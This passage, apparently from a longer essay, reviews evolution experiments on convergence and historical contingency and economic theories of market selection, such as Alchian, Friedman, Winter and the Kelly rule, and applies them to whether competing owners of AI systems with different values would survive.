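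Fitness on maltose behaved much like this in the real experiment. Populations that began far apart in fitness ended close together. History and chance had a stronger influence on cell size, which did not converge in the same way. If cells from three founders began with volumes of 6, 8 and 10 units and ended at 6.5, 8 and 9.5, the standard deviation would have fallen only from 2 to 1.5, and an observer could still tell which founder each population came from.

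Natural selection favours any mutation that raises fitness, whatever else it does to the cell. Founders that did badly on maltose also had more to gain, so diminishing returns helped them catch up. According to the website of Lenski's experiment, The LTEE, parallel fitness is perhaps unsurprising because fitness "integrates, rather than atomizes, the underlying changes". One population can take up sugar faster and another can start growing sooner, yet both can reach the same fitness. Cell size was only weakly related to fitness in the maltose experiment, so selection did little to bring the populations to a common size. That can change with the environment and the time available, as when all twelve populations on glucose evolved larger cells.

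Travisano's founders had evolved apart for only 2,000 generations, in identical flasks. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments, 14 of which gave lineages different histories before testing them under the same conditions. In several of these, lineages again reached similar fitness but remained genetically different. Among 230 yeast strains bred by crossing two very different parents, later adaptation largely erased the differences in fitness. But two closely related strains of a virus differed in their capacity to improve, and *E. coli* from different host animals adapted to glucose at different rates, even after accounting for their initial fitness. Blount and colleagues suggest that convergence weakens as lineages spend longer apart and in more distinct environments. They chose the studies for variety and did not pool the results statistically, so the survey supports this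 tendency but doesn't show how strong it is.

### Fruit flies that reversed course

Two experiments published in 2026 appear to give opposite results on how much history matters. *Beyond fixation* (Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) used fruit flies that had spent hundreds of generations on different breeding schedules. Researchers bred some populations every 10 days, which favours flies that mature and reproduce early, and others every 28 days, which favours flies that reproduce later. The flies bred every 10 days evolved to develop sooner, lay more eggs early in life and die younger. The oldest of these 10-day populations had been on that schedule for about 1,200 generations.

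Arnold and colleagues then swapped the schedules, with ten populations moving in each direction. Flies moved to the slow schedule at first differed from the established slow flies in age at death, but after about 51 generations the difference was no longer statistically significant. Flies moved to the fast schedule had matched the established fast flies by the time the researchers checked them, after about 143 generations. The time they took to develop into pupae also converged.

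The genetic results are more surprising. The researchers tracked variants at about 1.39 million sites in the genome. At almost 600,000 of these, the variants' frequencies changed differently in the two groups, mostly in opposite directions. By the end, no site differed significantly between the flies that had switched and the established flies on the same schedule. However, only differences of at least 30 percentage points counted, so many smaller ones could remain. Arnold and colleagues say the flies on the slow schedule may still be adapting. Even so, these results make a large and lasting effect of the old schedule unlikely.

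It was unclear at first how the fast flies could change back, because they seemed to have lost many of the variants that suit a slow life. But ordinary sequencing, which read each site about 90 times, could easily miss a very rare variant. When the researchers read one fast population's DNA about 767 times per site, they found rare variants at 24,004 sites that had previously looked uniform. In a separate count, 38,227 of the sites that responded to the swap had shown no variation in any of the ten fast populations. The missing variants reappeared at every one of these sites in at least six of the ten populations, and within 65 generations they had reached an average frequency of 25 percent. Some of that consistency arises because the count includes only sites with a strong response, but new mutations could hardly have produced the same changes at so many sites in separate populations.

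Each population has only about 1,500 flies, so drift should have removed many rare variants over 1,000 generations, and luck is unlikely to explain why they lasted. Arnold and colleagues suggest that trade-offs preserved them. A variant that speeds up reproduction may be harmful in some other way, so selection never eliminates the alternative. They call this a working hypothesis, and other kinds of selection could have the same effect.

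*Parallel adaptive responses to postponed reproduction increase lifespan and immune defense* (Gamboa-Santarosa, Crestani and colleagues, 2026) also reports highly convergent genetic changes in ten fly populations selected for late reproduction, five from each of two ancestral backgrounds. However, all the flies in both experiments descend from one wild population sampled in a Massachusetts apple orchard. The results therefore show that selection can undo a recent separation, but not what would happen to lineages that had never shared a pool of variants.

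### Two yeasts in the same conditions

*Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares lineages that diverged much longer ago. Budding yeast, the species used in baking and brewing, shares about 4,500 of its roughly 6,000 genes with fission yeast, but the shared genes are no longer in the same order on the chromosomes. An earlier team had grown budding yeast for 10,000 generations in sugary medium with little oxygen. N'Guessan and colleagues put fission yeast through the same procedure. They started 15 populations and lost five to contamination or pipetting errors.

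All ten surviving fission yeast populations became fitter than their ancestor, but they gained less than budding yeast had, even though they started out less fit and the least fit populations usually improve fastest. The likely reason is that budding yeast had a long history of living with little oxygen and ferments sugar well in those conditions, while fission yeast ferments it poorly. Fission yeast's history may have left it with fewer good ways to improve, though the experiment does not test this directly.

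Fission yeast populations often resembled each other. Five of the ten acquired mutations in or near *pyk1*, a gene that influences how the cell divides its sugar between respiration and fermentation. Mutations in budding yeast had instead concentrated in genes for making adenine (a component of DNA), genes for mating, and the Ras pathway, which helps control growth. Seven of the fission yeast populations became more sensitive to hydrogen peroxide, apparently as a side effect of adapting to low oxygen, which had not happened in budding yeast.

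Some of these differences have simple explanations. The budding yeast strain had a broken gene that made a toxic substance build up, and further mutations in the adenine pathway stopped the buildup. The fission yeast strain had no such defect, and its mating genes are inactive in rich medium, so it would gain little by disabling them. The Ras pathway is a better example of divergence. Budding yeast populations often disabled one of two genes that restrain Ras, but none of the fission yeast populations mutated their versions of these genes.

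Distance between species does not fully predict which genes change, either. Mutations also repeatedly hit the *E. coli* counterpart of *pyk1*, so fission yeast shared this target with a bacterium and not with the other yeast. This comparison essentially has only two founders, whereas Travisano had twelve. Evolving ten populations from the same strain shows how repeatable evolution is from that starting point, but does not add another. Because the two founders differ in many ways at once, the comparison cannot show which part of the yeasts' history made the difference.

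### A single lost gene

A much smaller difference can also have large effects. In *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) compared normal *E. coli* with a strain that lacked a working copy of one gene, *fimA*. This gene codes for the main component of the hair-like appendages that the bacteria use to stick together and form a film. Each strain evolved in six flasks and six tubes for 91 days, or about 215 generations. Shaking kept the flasks well mixed, while the tubes had more oxygen at the surface than below, so they offered more than one habitat.

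Losing the gene was an advantage at first because making the appendages takes energy. The strain without *fimA* outcompeted the normal one in both kinds of vessel, and in flasks the normal strain had almost vanished after a day. But normal populations in the tubes then evolved to form more film, which let them colonize the surface, and the strain without *fimA* could not do this. After 91 days, its populations in tubes had an average fitness of 1.04 relative to their ancestor, compared with averages of 1.29 to 1.40 in the other three groups, including the same strain in flasks.

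These figures exaggerate the gap, because each strain was measured against its own ancestor and the strain without *fimA* had started ahead. Patton and colleagues therefore also tested the evolved normal bacteria against the ancestor without *fimA*. The evolved bacteria had overtaken it in both vessels, but in tubes the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). *E. coli* has eleven other sets of genes for similar appendages, which are normally switched off. At least six work when researchers switch them on, but no population evolved a way to switch them on itself. Patton and colleagues call the loss an evolutionary trap. It may not be permanent, since the experiment lasted 215 generations and Lenski's citrate eaters took 31,000 to appear.

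Dependence on earlier mutations can make later ones easier to predict, rather than drive lineages apart, if each population tends to acquire the same mutation first. Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024), in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, followed five populations that have had no fresh food since 2015 and live on the remains of dead cells. Over six years, about 88 percent of the mutations in bacteria with normal mutation rates fell in places that mutated in at least two populations, though these places make up less than 6 percent of the genome. More than a third of the repeatedly mutated places tended to mutate together with at least one other, usually in a consistent order, which suggests that the earlier mutation made the later one useful. This evidence is statistical, and some of the pairs may have another explanation.

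### Why some lineages converge

Close ancestry would explain why the flies converged and the yeasts did not. It also fits Ord's observation that nearly two thirds of reported cases of convergence involve species from the same family. But close relatives often live in similar places, so shared conditions may explain part of this pattern. Smith, Smith and colleagues found in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* that old and recent differences both affected fitness, but only the recent ones did so predictably. The *fimA* experiment shows that two almost identical lineages can diverge if their one difference blocks the best route. N'Guessan's team has also evolved five species of budding yeast alongside the fission yeast, and those results could show whether convergence weakens steadily as lineages become more distantly related.

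If ancestry matters in the same way for owners, two AI companies founded by former colleagues should converge more easily than a company and a state. But a single difference may matter more than overall similarity. The refusing owner could resemble the growth owner in everything except a rule against selling weapons. If selling weapons is the best route to further growth, the refusing owner would fall behind, like the bacteria in the tubes. Otherwise the rule might not slow its growth, just as losing *fimA* did no lasting harm in the flasks.

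Another explanation is that the flies shared a large reserve of variants, while the yeasts had to wait for new mutations. Izutsu and Lenski (2022) point out that evolution experiments differ in how much adaptation relies on variation present at the start. A shared reserve explains why the flies changed so quickly and why the same variants spread in different populations. It may also explain why studies of long-lived flies from different founding populations keep identifying different genes, as Gamboa-Santarosa and colleagues note, although low statistical power could also be the reason. But convergence in fitness doesn't require a shared reserve, since each of Travisano's populations began from a single bacterium and still caught up. A shared reserve seems to mainly affect whether lineages adapt in the same way.

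An owner's reserve consists of skills, records and plans that it does not currently use. A company that closes a division can reopen it when conditions change without starting again, provided it kept the people who understood the business. Owners with access to the same knowledge through their AI systems would have a shared reserve, which should make their strategies more alike. A shared reserve would also make convergence easier to reverse. The flies lost the habits of 1,000 generations within several dozen generations, and owners who had converged on one strategy might diverge just as quickly when conditions change.

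The strength of selection on a trait helps explain which traits converge. Travisano's populations converged much more in fitness than in cell size. The fly researchers measured age at death and speed of development, two traits under strong selection from the breeding schedule. But populations under strong selection also need a usable way to improve. Selection for fitness was strong in fission yeast and in the bacteria without *fimA*, yet both gained less than their counterparts.

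For owners, competition acts most directly on growth, so differences that hardly affect growth could last for a very long time, as differences in cell size did. If two owners start with equal wealth, and one grows at 10 percent a year while the other gives up 0.01 percentage points of that growth for something it values, the second still holds 49.5 percent of their combined wealth after 200 years. The welfare owner gives up 300 times as much growth each year, so the persistence of differences in cell size is no reason to expect its difference from other owners to last.

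## Whether competition removes firms that do not maximize profit

In the 200-year example, the welfare owner lost nearly all of its share because it grew more slowly than the others. Economists have long used similar reasoning to defend the standard assumption that firms maximize profit. They argue that firms that fall short of the maximum should shrink relative to firms that reach it, until only maximizers remain. But the firm that earns the most profit does not necessarily grow fastest or last longest.

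### Alchian's argument from uncertainty

The argument came out of a dispute about how managers think. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces the dispute to 1939, when Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs, not by the calculations in economics textbooks. Richard Lester took this as evidence against the textbook theory, and Fritz Machlup replied that businessmen did reason much as the theory assumed. Armen Alchian, an economist who also worked at the military research organization RAND, thought both positions were irrelevant.

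Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) starts from the premise that a firm cannot know beforehand which action will bring the most profit. Each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. Suppose one product will earn anything from 0 to 20 million dollars and another from 8 to 10 million. The first has the higher average, but it may well earn less. An owner can prefer one range to the other, but the goal of maximizing profit doesn't determine which to choose.

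Alchian next assumes that firms stay in business if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers were thinking. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, because "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf".

The last premise is that firms differ. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the gas stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver has changed route. Surviving firms likewise look as if they had chosen well, and an economist who knows the conditions for survival can predict what kind of firm will remain.

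This lets economists predict the effects of a wage rise even if every employer truthfully denies reacting to it. Suppose two firms produce the same daily output. One employs ten workers and spends 200 dollars a day on machinery, while the other employs six and spends 600. At a daily wage of 100 dollars, each has costs of 1,200. If the wage rises to 120, the first firm's costs rise to 1,400 and the second's to 1,320. If each takes in 1,350 dollars a day, the first firm loses money and eventually closes. The industry then uses less labour per machine, as the textbook predicts, though neither firm changed its methods.

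Luck can also keep a firm alive for a very long time. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So a firm's survival for a hundred years doesn't prove that it was well managed unless we know how many firms started and what risks they took.

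Alchian thought that real firms copy successful rivals and learn by trial and error rather than act at random, but he doubted that either process leads to the best possible strategy. He compares a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. This is the problem of several fitness peaks again. In a changing environment, a firm can't even tell whether its last step was an improvement, because conditions have changed since the step before.

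### Friedman's stronger claim

Milton Friedman used this reasoning in his 1953 essay on economic method to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. He argued that firms behave as if they were rationally maximizing their expected returns. A business that behaves this way, whether by calculation, habit or chance, will prosper and gain resources to expand, while other businesses will lose resources. In his view, the assumption therefore summarizes the conditions for survival, and economists can use it without believing that managers do the calculations.

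*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes Stephen Enke, who argued in 1951 that intense competition would eventually leave only firms that had come close to the optimum. His argument was an intermediate step between Alchian's and Friedman's. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out that Alchian expected selection only to favour the relatively better firms, while Friedman expected it to produce optimization. Suppose the best available strategy would return 10 percent a year, but the firms in a market use strategies that return 2, 3 and 4 percent. Alchian's argument predicts that the firm earning 4 percent will win. Friedman's argument works only if some firm has found the 10 percent strategy.

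Friedman's claim also has an exception for firms that receive outside money, which can survive despite losses. A state can fund an unprofitable AI company from taxes, and a rich founder can fund one from past gains. Whether the company survives competition then depends on the owner's total resources, which a loss in one business may hardly affect.

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014) uses Alchian's argument to defend apparent defects of profitable firms. Excessive bureaucracy, for example, may protect a firm from the biased judgments of its staff, and the paper treats the persistence of such features as strong evidence that they help. The evidence is weaker than that, because competition acts on whole firms rather than individual features. Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization* cites the economist Sidney Winter's warning that a firm with one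 very good solution can survive blunders elsewhere, and that other firms may copy the blunders along with the solution. A useless mutation spread through one of Lenski's populations in a similar way.

### Winter and the need for persistent behaviour

In 1964, Winter published the first thorough analysis of when Friedman's conclusion would hold. He built on Edith Penrose's objection that competition among firms presupposes some motive. Winter argued that selection works only if successful firms grow and keep doing what made them successful. If a firm's behaviour this year had no connection with its behaviour last year, a profitable year would give more money to a firm that was about to do something else.

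Winter therefore separates a firm's actions from the rules that produce them. For example, a firm might always set its price 20 percent above average cost. Its price changes whenever its costs do, but the rule stays the same. Profits depend on the action, while the rule persists as the firm expands.

Competition may not remove a firm that follows a simpler rule instead of maximizing profit. Suppose the most profitable mark-up happens to be 20 percent. A firm that recalculates the best price every month and a firm that always adds 20 percent will then charge the same price and earn the same profit. Tokumaru describes Winter's "selection equilibrium", in which some of the remaining firms are not maximizers, but all earn zero economic profit (just enough to stay in business), so none grows or shrinks. If the best mark-up later becomes 35 percent, the firm that still adds 20 percent will earn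 less than the maximizer, but both rules may survive if conditions change again before that firm is driven out.

Growth can also undo the advantage that caused it. When profitable firms expand, they buy more inputs and sell more output, which changes prices, and their methods may no longer be the most profitable at the new prices. Firms with worse rules can remain the majority if enough of them keep entering, even when competition removes them four times as fast as maximizers. If 10 maximizers enter a market every year and last 20 years on average, while 90 firms with worse rules enter every year and last 5 years on average, the market will eventually contain about 200 maximizers and 450 of the other firms.

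Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, partly defend Friedman's argument. In their main model, firms cannot borrow, and they grow only by reinvesting what they earn. A profit maximizer drives out a less profitable firm if its return is consistently higher and the two owners are equally patient. Suppose instead that a less patient owner gets back 1.10 dollars for every dollar invested and reinvests 95 percent of the proceeds, while a more patient owner gets back 1.08 dollars and reinvests 98 percent. The first owner's capital grows by 4.5 percent a year and the second's by 5.8 percent, so the more profitable firm loses share.

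Even after the non-maximizers have gone, the market may not behave as textbooks predict. Money keeps moving between maximizers that use different technologies. This changes output and prices, and therefore which technology is most profitable. In some of Blume and Easley's examples, the cycle never ends. They take this as support for Tjalling Koopmans's earlier argument that economists who believe in profit maximization because of selection should put the selection process into their models.

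### Hurting a rival more than oneself

If survival depends on being ahead of rivals, as in Alchian's remark about loafing runners, a firm can improve its chances by slowing them down. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, argues that this undermines Friedman's claim when firms have market power, meaning they are large enough to affect prices. A firm that gives up some profit is less likely to survive than if it had maximized, but it is still more likely to survive than its profit-maximizing rivals if the move costs them even more.

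In a simple example, two firms sell the same product, which costs 10 dollars per unit to make. The price in dollars is 100 minus their combined output. Each firm also pays 700 dollars in fixed costs. The table shows what each earns before fixed costs.

| Output of A | Output of B | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 800 | 600 |
| 40 | 25 | 35 | 1,000 | 625 |
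| 40 | 40 | 20 | 400 | 400 |

In the first row, neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output, and both can pay their fixed costs. Firm A then raises its output to 40. This lowers A's profit by 100 dollars and B's by 300, so B can no longer cover its fixed costs. B's most profitable response is to cut its output to 25, but it is still 75 dollars short, and A earns more than before. If B matches A's output instead, both lose money and the firm with larger reserves wins. A firm that always maximizes its own profit is therefore easy to drive out in this contest.

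The difference between the two firms' earnings is (price − 10) × (A's output − B's output). As long as the price is above 10, the firm with the larger output earns more, so each has a reason to outproduce the other. They stop increasing output only when the price has fallen to 10 and neither earns anything. Customers benefit, but the owners could have earned 900 each by ignoring their relative position. A firm too small to affect the price cannot hurt its rivals this way, and would only reduce its own profit by producing too much.

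Schaffer's point also depends on whom a firm has to outdo. Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, considers an economy of many two-firm markets, in which each firm must match the economy's average profit in the long run. In the example above, two firms that each held their output to 22.5 would each earn about 1,010 dollars. If many pairs did this, a firm that cut its own profit to beat its one rival would fall far below the average. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, similarly note that a standard model of evolution, which compares types across a whole population, rules out spiteful behaviour. They propose a version in which selection depends on local outcomes.

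A contest among a few AI owners is closer to Schaffer's case than to a market with thousands of shops. Besides hoarding chips, an owner could sell AI services below cost to hurt its rivals. But with three owners, a fight between two may mainly benefit the third.

### Why dividend maximizers run out of money

Schaffer's maximizers fail because of what their rivals do. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, found a reason for failure that would apply even to a firm with no direct rivals. They define profit as the expected value of the money owners will take out of the firm, with later payments counting for less. In their model, a firm's earnings fluctuate at random, and it goes bankrupt if its capital runs out.

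Money left in the firm can earn more and protects against a run of losses. But both benefits diminish as capital grows, so beyond a certain level the owners gain more by taking the next dollar out. They therefore maximize their expected payments by taking nothing while capital is below this level and everything above it, which caps the firm's reserves. Each time capital reaches the cap, there is some chance that a run of losses will use it all up before it returns, so the firm is certain to go bankrupt eventually. If the chance were 1 percent each time, 37 percent of such firms would survive 100 rounds and fewer than 1 percent would survive 500.

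A more cautious firm can last forever. In Dutta and Radner's simplest example, a firm earns *m* a year on average, pays out a smaller amount *w*, and starts with capital *y*. If the variance of its annual earnings is *s*, its probability of never going bankrupt is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y / s]

Suppose a firm has 50 million dollars and earns an average of 10 million a year, with a standard deviation of 10 million (so *s* is 100). If it pays out 8 million a year, it has an 86 percent chance of surviving forever. If it pays out 5 million, the chance is over 99 percent, and if it pays out the full 10 million, it is certain to fail eventually. A firm that pays out less is more likely to survive because its reserves tend to grow, which makes bad years less dangerous over time.

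Tokumaru describes a 1986 simulation by Ulrich Witt in which profit-maximizing firms were the most profitable but survived less well than firms that followed adaptive rules. The profit-maximizing firms were vulnerable because they operated close to the ideal size and had little spare capacity when demand changed unexpectedly.

Dutta and Radner argue that investors will finance firms that hoard money, because they only require the market rate of return. If a very productive firm could give investors $1.50 of value for each dollar invested, and the market requires $1.20, its manager can use some of the difference to build up reserves. This freedom disappears if anyone can instantly copy the best firm without limit, because all firms then have to offer the maximum return. If copying takes any time at all, some cautious firms still get funding.

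Dutta and Radner then let new firms enter in every period. The number of dividend maximizers levels off because they keep failing, while the firms that never fail accumulate, until almost none of the existing firms are maximizers. This may take a very long time. If 100 maximizers enter each year and last 30 years on average, there will be about 3,000 of them at any time. If only one of each year's entrants survives forever, it will take 3,000 years for there to be as many survivors. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about what a market will look like after a few decades.

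The result also assumes that failing firms cannot easily raise new money, or that doing so becomes more expensive each time. The main model leaves out takeovers, which might remove managers who hoard too much. It also leaves out competition for customers, though Dutta and Radner's preliminary work suggested that such competition guarantees neither the survival nor the failure of maximizers.

Dutta and Radner's maximizer takes money out of the firm, unlike the growth owner. The welfare owner also takes money out, but it could survive indefinitely if it spent less than it earned and built up a reserve. Its problem in the 200-year example was a shrinking share, not bankruptcy.

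### How strongly markets shift output

To measure how fast selection works, economists usually track productivity, the output a firm gets from its inputs, because they can seldom observe whether a firm maximizes profit. In *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan traced the sources of productivity growth in American manufacturing from 1977 to 1987. About half came from plants that improved while keeping their share of output, and about a quarter from new plants replacing those that closed. Most of the rest came from plants that both improved and expanded.

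In retail, by contrast, a 2006 study of American shops in the 1990s by the same three economists found that virtually all growth in output per worker came from more productive new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed. A disproportionate share of that growth came from new branches of national chains displacing independent shops. Replacement of less productive businesses can therefore be the main source of productivity growth in one industry and a secondary source in another, even within the same country.

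In other countries, large differences between firms have persisted. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow (2009), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, estimated that manufacturing productivity would rise by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India if labour and capital were distributed among factories as efficiently as in the United States. Part of the measured gap may come from errors in the data, but the figures suggest that weak firms can keep a great deal of labour and capital for a long time.

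Selection has also weakened in the United States. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Ryan Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020) found that more productive businesses still tended to expand employment faster than less productive ones, but that this gap had shrunk over recent decades. Differences in productivity between businesses had if anything increased, so a narrowing of those differences does not explain the change.

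Efficiency is only one of the things that help a firm survive. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied plants that make simple products, such as concrete and ice, for which they could separate physical output from prices. Efficient plants were more likely to survive, but so were plants that faced strong demand, and demand had the larger effect. An inefficient plant may outlast an efficient one if it has a better location. An AI owner with loyal customers or a protected home market could likewise survive with a worse strategy than its rivals.

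### Profit, growth and survival

A firm can reinvest profit to grow or save it to survive bad years, but profit paid out to the owners does neither. Competition therefore selects for growth and survival, and for profit only to the extent that it contributes to them. Growth and survival can also conflict.

Suppose 500 firms follow a risky strategy that makes them grow by 12 percent a year but gives each a 3 percent chance every year of failing and losing all its wealth. Another 500 firms grow by 8 percent a year and never fail. After 100 years, about 24 of the risky firms remain, alongside all 500 safe ones. Those 24 should hold about 64 percent of all wealth, because they have grown so much more. Competition therefore appears to favour caution if we count firms, but growth if we measure wealth.

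If there were only three owners, and just one followed the risky strategy instead of 500, that owner would have a 5 percent chance of lasting the century. After it failed, a slower owner would hold everything. The fastest growers can end up with most of the wealth when there are many competitors, even if nearly all of those growers fail. With few competitors, the likely winner is the fastest grower whose strategy doesn't expose it to ruin.

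## Which owner ends up with the wealth

Growth and caution can conflict, as they did for the firms that grew by 12 percent a year but risked losing everything. In a simple betting market, economists can calculate which balance between the two gains the most wealth in the long run. Lawrence Blume and David Easley did this in 1992, and their *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) surveys the work that followed. They ask which investors survive, as Alchian had asked about firms. Survival depends on how much of their wealth investors reinvest and how accurately they bet. What investors want the wealth for usually matters only if it affects one of these.

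### How wealth shares change

Each round of the model has an uncertain outcome. Owners bet on it by buying contracts that pay one dollar if a particular outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. There might be two outcomes, A and B, such as a new chip factory opening on time or late. An owner with wealth *w* reinvests a fraction *r* and spends the rest. It puts a fraction *a* of the reinvested money on A and the remainder on B. If a contract on A costs *q* dollars and A occurs, the owner ends the round with

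w′ = r × a × w / q

A rival pays the same price, so *q* drops out when we compare two owners:

w<sub>1</sub>′ / w<sub>2</sub>′ = (r<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> / r<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub>) × (w<sub>1</sub> / w<sub>2</sub>)

If B occurs, 1 − a takes the place of *a*. These factors multiply from round to round, so their logarithms add up, and over many rounds the average addition settles near its expected value. If the true probability of A is *p*, an owner's long-run fitness is therefore

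log r + p log a + (1 − p) log(1 − a)

The first term increases with saving, and the other two increase with the money an owner has on the outcome that occurs. If one owner has a higher total than all the others, its share of the wealth approaches 100 percent.

For example, two owners each have 100 dollars and reinvest everything. A has a probability of 60 percent. The first owner puts 60 dollars on A and 40 on B, while the second puts 50 on each. Of the 200 dollars, 110 are on A, so a contract on A costs 0.55 dollars and one on B costs 0.45. If A occurs, the first owner ends up with 109.09 dollars and the second with 90.91. If B occurs, they end up with 88.89 and 111.11. The first owner's wealth relative to the second's is multiplied by 1.2 if A occurs and by 0.8 if B occurs. The expected change in its logarithm is 0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8, or 0.0201 a round.

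No other division of the money does better than the first owner's. The betting terms in the formula are largest when p/a = (1 − p)/(1 − a), which requires *a* = *p*. Betting in proportion to the true probabilities is called the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who introduced it in 1956. If all owners reinvest the same fraction and only one follows the rule, that owner eventually ends up with all the wealth.

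The Kelly rule does not maximize expected wealth. *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets* (Blume, 2011) illustrates this with a bet that doubles the stake with a probability of two thirds and otherwise loses it. Betting everything on each of 50 days gives an expected final wealth of 1.77 million times the starting amount. But that average comes entirely from the roughly one in 640 million chance of winning every day, and in all other cases the gambler ends with nothing. The Kelly rule stakes a third of current wealth each day, which typically multiplies wealth about 17-fold over the 50 days. Fast long-run growth therefore depends on avoiding ruin, and the Kelly rule is exactly as cautious as it needs to be to maximize that growth.

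Prices change as wealth moves between owners, because the market price is an average of the owners' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. In the example with two owners, the price of A started at 0.55 and approaches 0.60 as the first owner gains nearly all the wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, show that wealth shares change in the same way as the probabilities a statistician assigns to rival theories as evidence comes in. The market therefore seems to learn, even though no owner has changed their beliefs. This process can't make the market more accurate than its best-informed owner, because it only shifts wealth among owners whose beliefs stay the same.

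### The cost of spending 2 percent a year

Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and make the same investments, so they earn the same return. One spends 2 percent of its wealth every year, and the other spends nothing. The ratio of the spender's wealth to the saver's then falls by 2 percent each year.

| Years | Spender's wealth relative to the saver's | Spender's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
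| 50 | 0.364 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.133 | 12% |
| 200 | 0.018 | 2% |

The return cancels out, so these shares are the same whether both owners earn 3 percent a year or 30 percent. If better AI raised everyone's returns, the spender would become far richer, but its share would decline just as fast.

The owner's share keeps falling because its spending grows with its wealth. With a fixed budget, the share eventually levels off. If two owners each start with 100 million dollars and earn 10 percent a year, and one spends 2 million every year, the payments cost that owner as much as giving up 22 million at the start, and its share settles at 44 percent. An owner could therefore run hospitals of a fixed size forever and lose only a limited amount of influence, but its influence would keep shrinking if the hospital system grew in proportion to its wealth.

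Spending 2 percent of wealth each round reduces growth almost exactly as much as betting 50:50 when the true odds are 60:40, since the logarithm of 0.98 is −0.0202. But spending lowers an owner's share steadily, while an inaccurate bettor can be lucky. The 50:50 bettor has a 23 percent chance of being ahead of the Kelly bettor after 50 rounds and a 9 percent chance after 200. The chance falls below one in a thousand only after about 1,000 rounds.

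An accurate owner that spends 2 percent a round and a 50:50 bettor that spends nothing differ in fitness by less than 0.0001, so luck would outweigh the difference for millions of rounds. Blume and Easley found that two owners with exactly equal fitness but different beliefs never reach a stable division of the wealth. Each repeatedly comes close to owning everything and then loses most of it.

### Patience, beliefs and the purpose of wealth

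In these examples, owners follow fixed rules for saving and betting. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) instead let owners choose when and how much to spend according to their own preferences. The discount factor, β, measures an owner's patience. If β is 0.97, a benefit next year counts for 97 percent as much as the same benefit now. A separate payoff function describes how much the owner values each amount of spending. The faster the value of extra spending falls as spending rises, the more the owner dislikes risk.

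Their theorem assumes complete markets, in which owners can bet on every possible outcome. It also assumes that total resources neither grow without limit nor dwindle to nothing. Each owner then has a survival index, which is simplest when every round has the same probabilities:

log β − Σ p log(p / b)

Here *p* is the true probability of an outcome, *b* is the probability the owner assigns to it, and the sum covers all outcomes. The sum is zero for correct beliefs and 0.0201 for an owner who believes the odds are 50:50 when they are really 60:40. If an owner's index is below the highest in the market, the owner's spending eventually shrinks to nothing. The index does not include the payoff function.

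The proof compares what an extra dollar of spending is worth to two owners. Each owner buys future spending until the benefit of another dollar, weighted by patience and by how likely the owner thinks that future is, matches its price. Both face the same prices. After *t* years, the value of an extra dollar to owner 2, divided by its value to owner 1, therefore equals

constant × (β<sub>1</sub> / β<sub>2</sub>)<sup>t</sup> × (B<sub>1</sub> / B<sub>2</sub>)

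where B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that the owners had assigned to the events that actually happened. If owner 1 has the higher index, this ratio grows without limit. Owner 1 can't spend more than the economy contains, so an extra dollar always keeps some value to it. The value of an extra dollar to owner 2 must therefore rise without limit, which happens only as owner 2's spending falls towards zero. The payoff functions can affect how quickly this happens, but not who disappears.

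Blume and Easley also describe this result as a trade. Owners with different fixed beliefs disagree about which long sequences of events are possible, and each sells its claims on the sequences it considers impossible. As a result, only an owner with correct beliefs still holds claims on the sequence that occurs.

Patience can make up for inaccurate beliefs, so market selection doesn't always favor the more accurate owner. Suppose one owner has correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.96, which gives it an index of −0.041. Another believes the odds are 50:50 when they are 60:40, but its discount factor of 0.99 gives it an index of −0.030. The second owner ends up with the wealth, and market prices settle permanently at its mistaken 50:50 odds.

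This theorem is consistent with the 1992 result that an investor with correct beliefs could lose everything by investing too cautiously, because that result assumed owners reinvest equal fractions of their wealth. When owners choose how much to save, a cautious owner also adjusts its saving, and under the theorem's assumptions the effects of its cautious investing and adjusted saving on its survival cancel out.

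Survival in such a market does not depend directly on what owners want their wealth for. An owner who builds hospitals and one who builds casinos both survive if they are equally patient and have correct beliefs. However, patience depends partly on values. An owner who wants to help people who are ill today has more reason to spend now than one who wants a monument to stand for a thousand years, unless the first can postpone spending until the competition is over. Competition can therefore favour some values over others by favouring patience. If obedient AI systems gave all owners equally good forecasts, patience alone would determine who survived.

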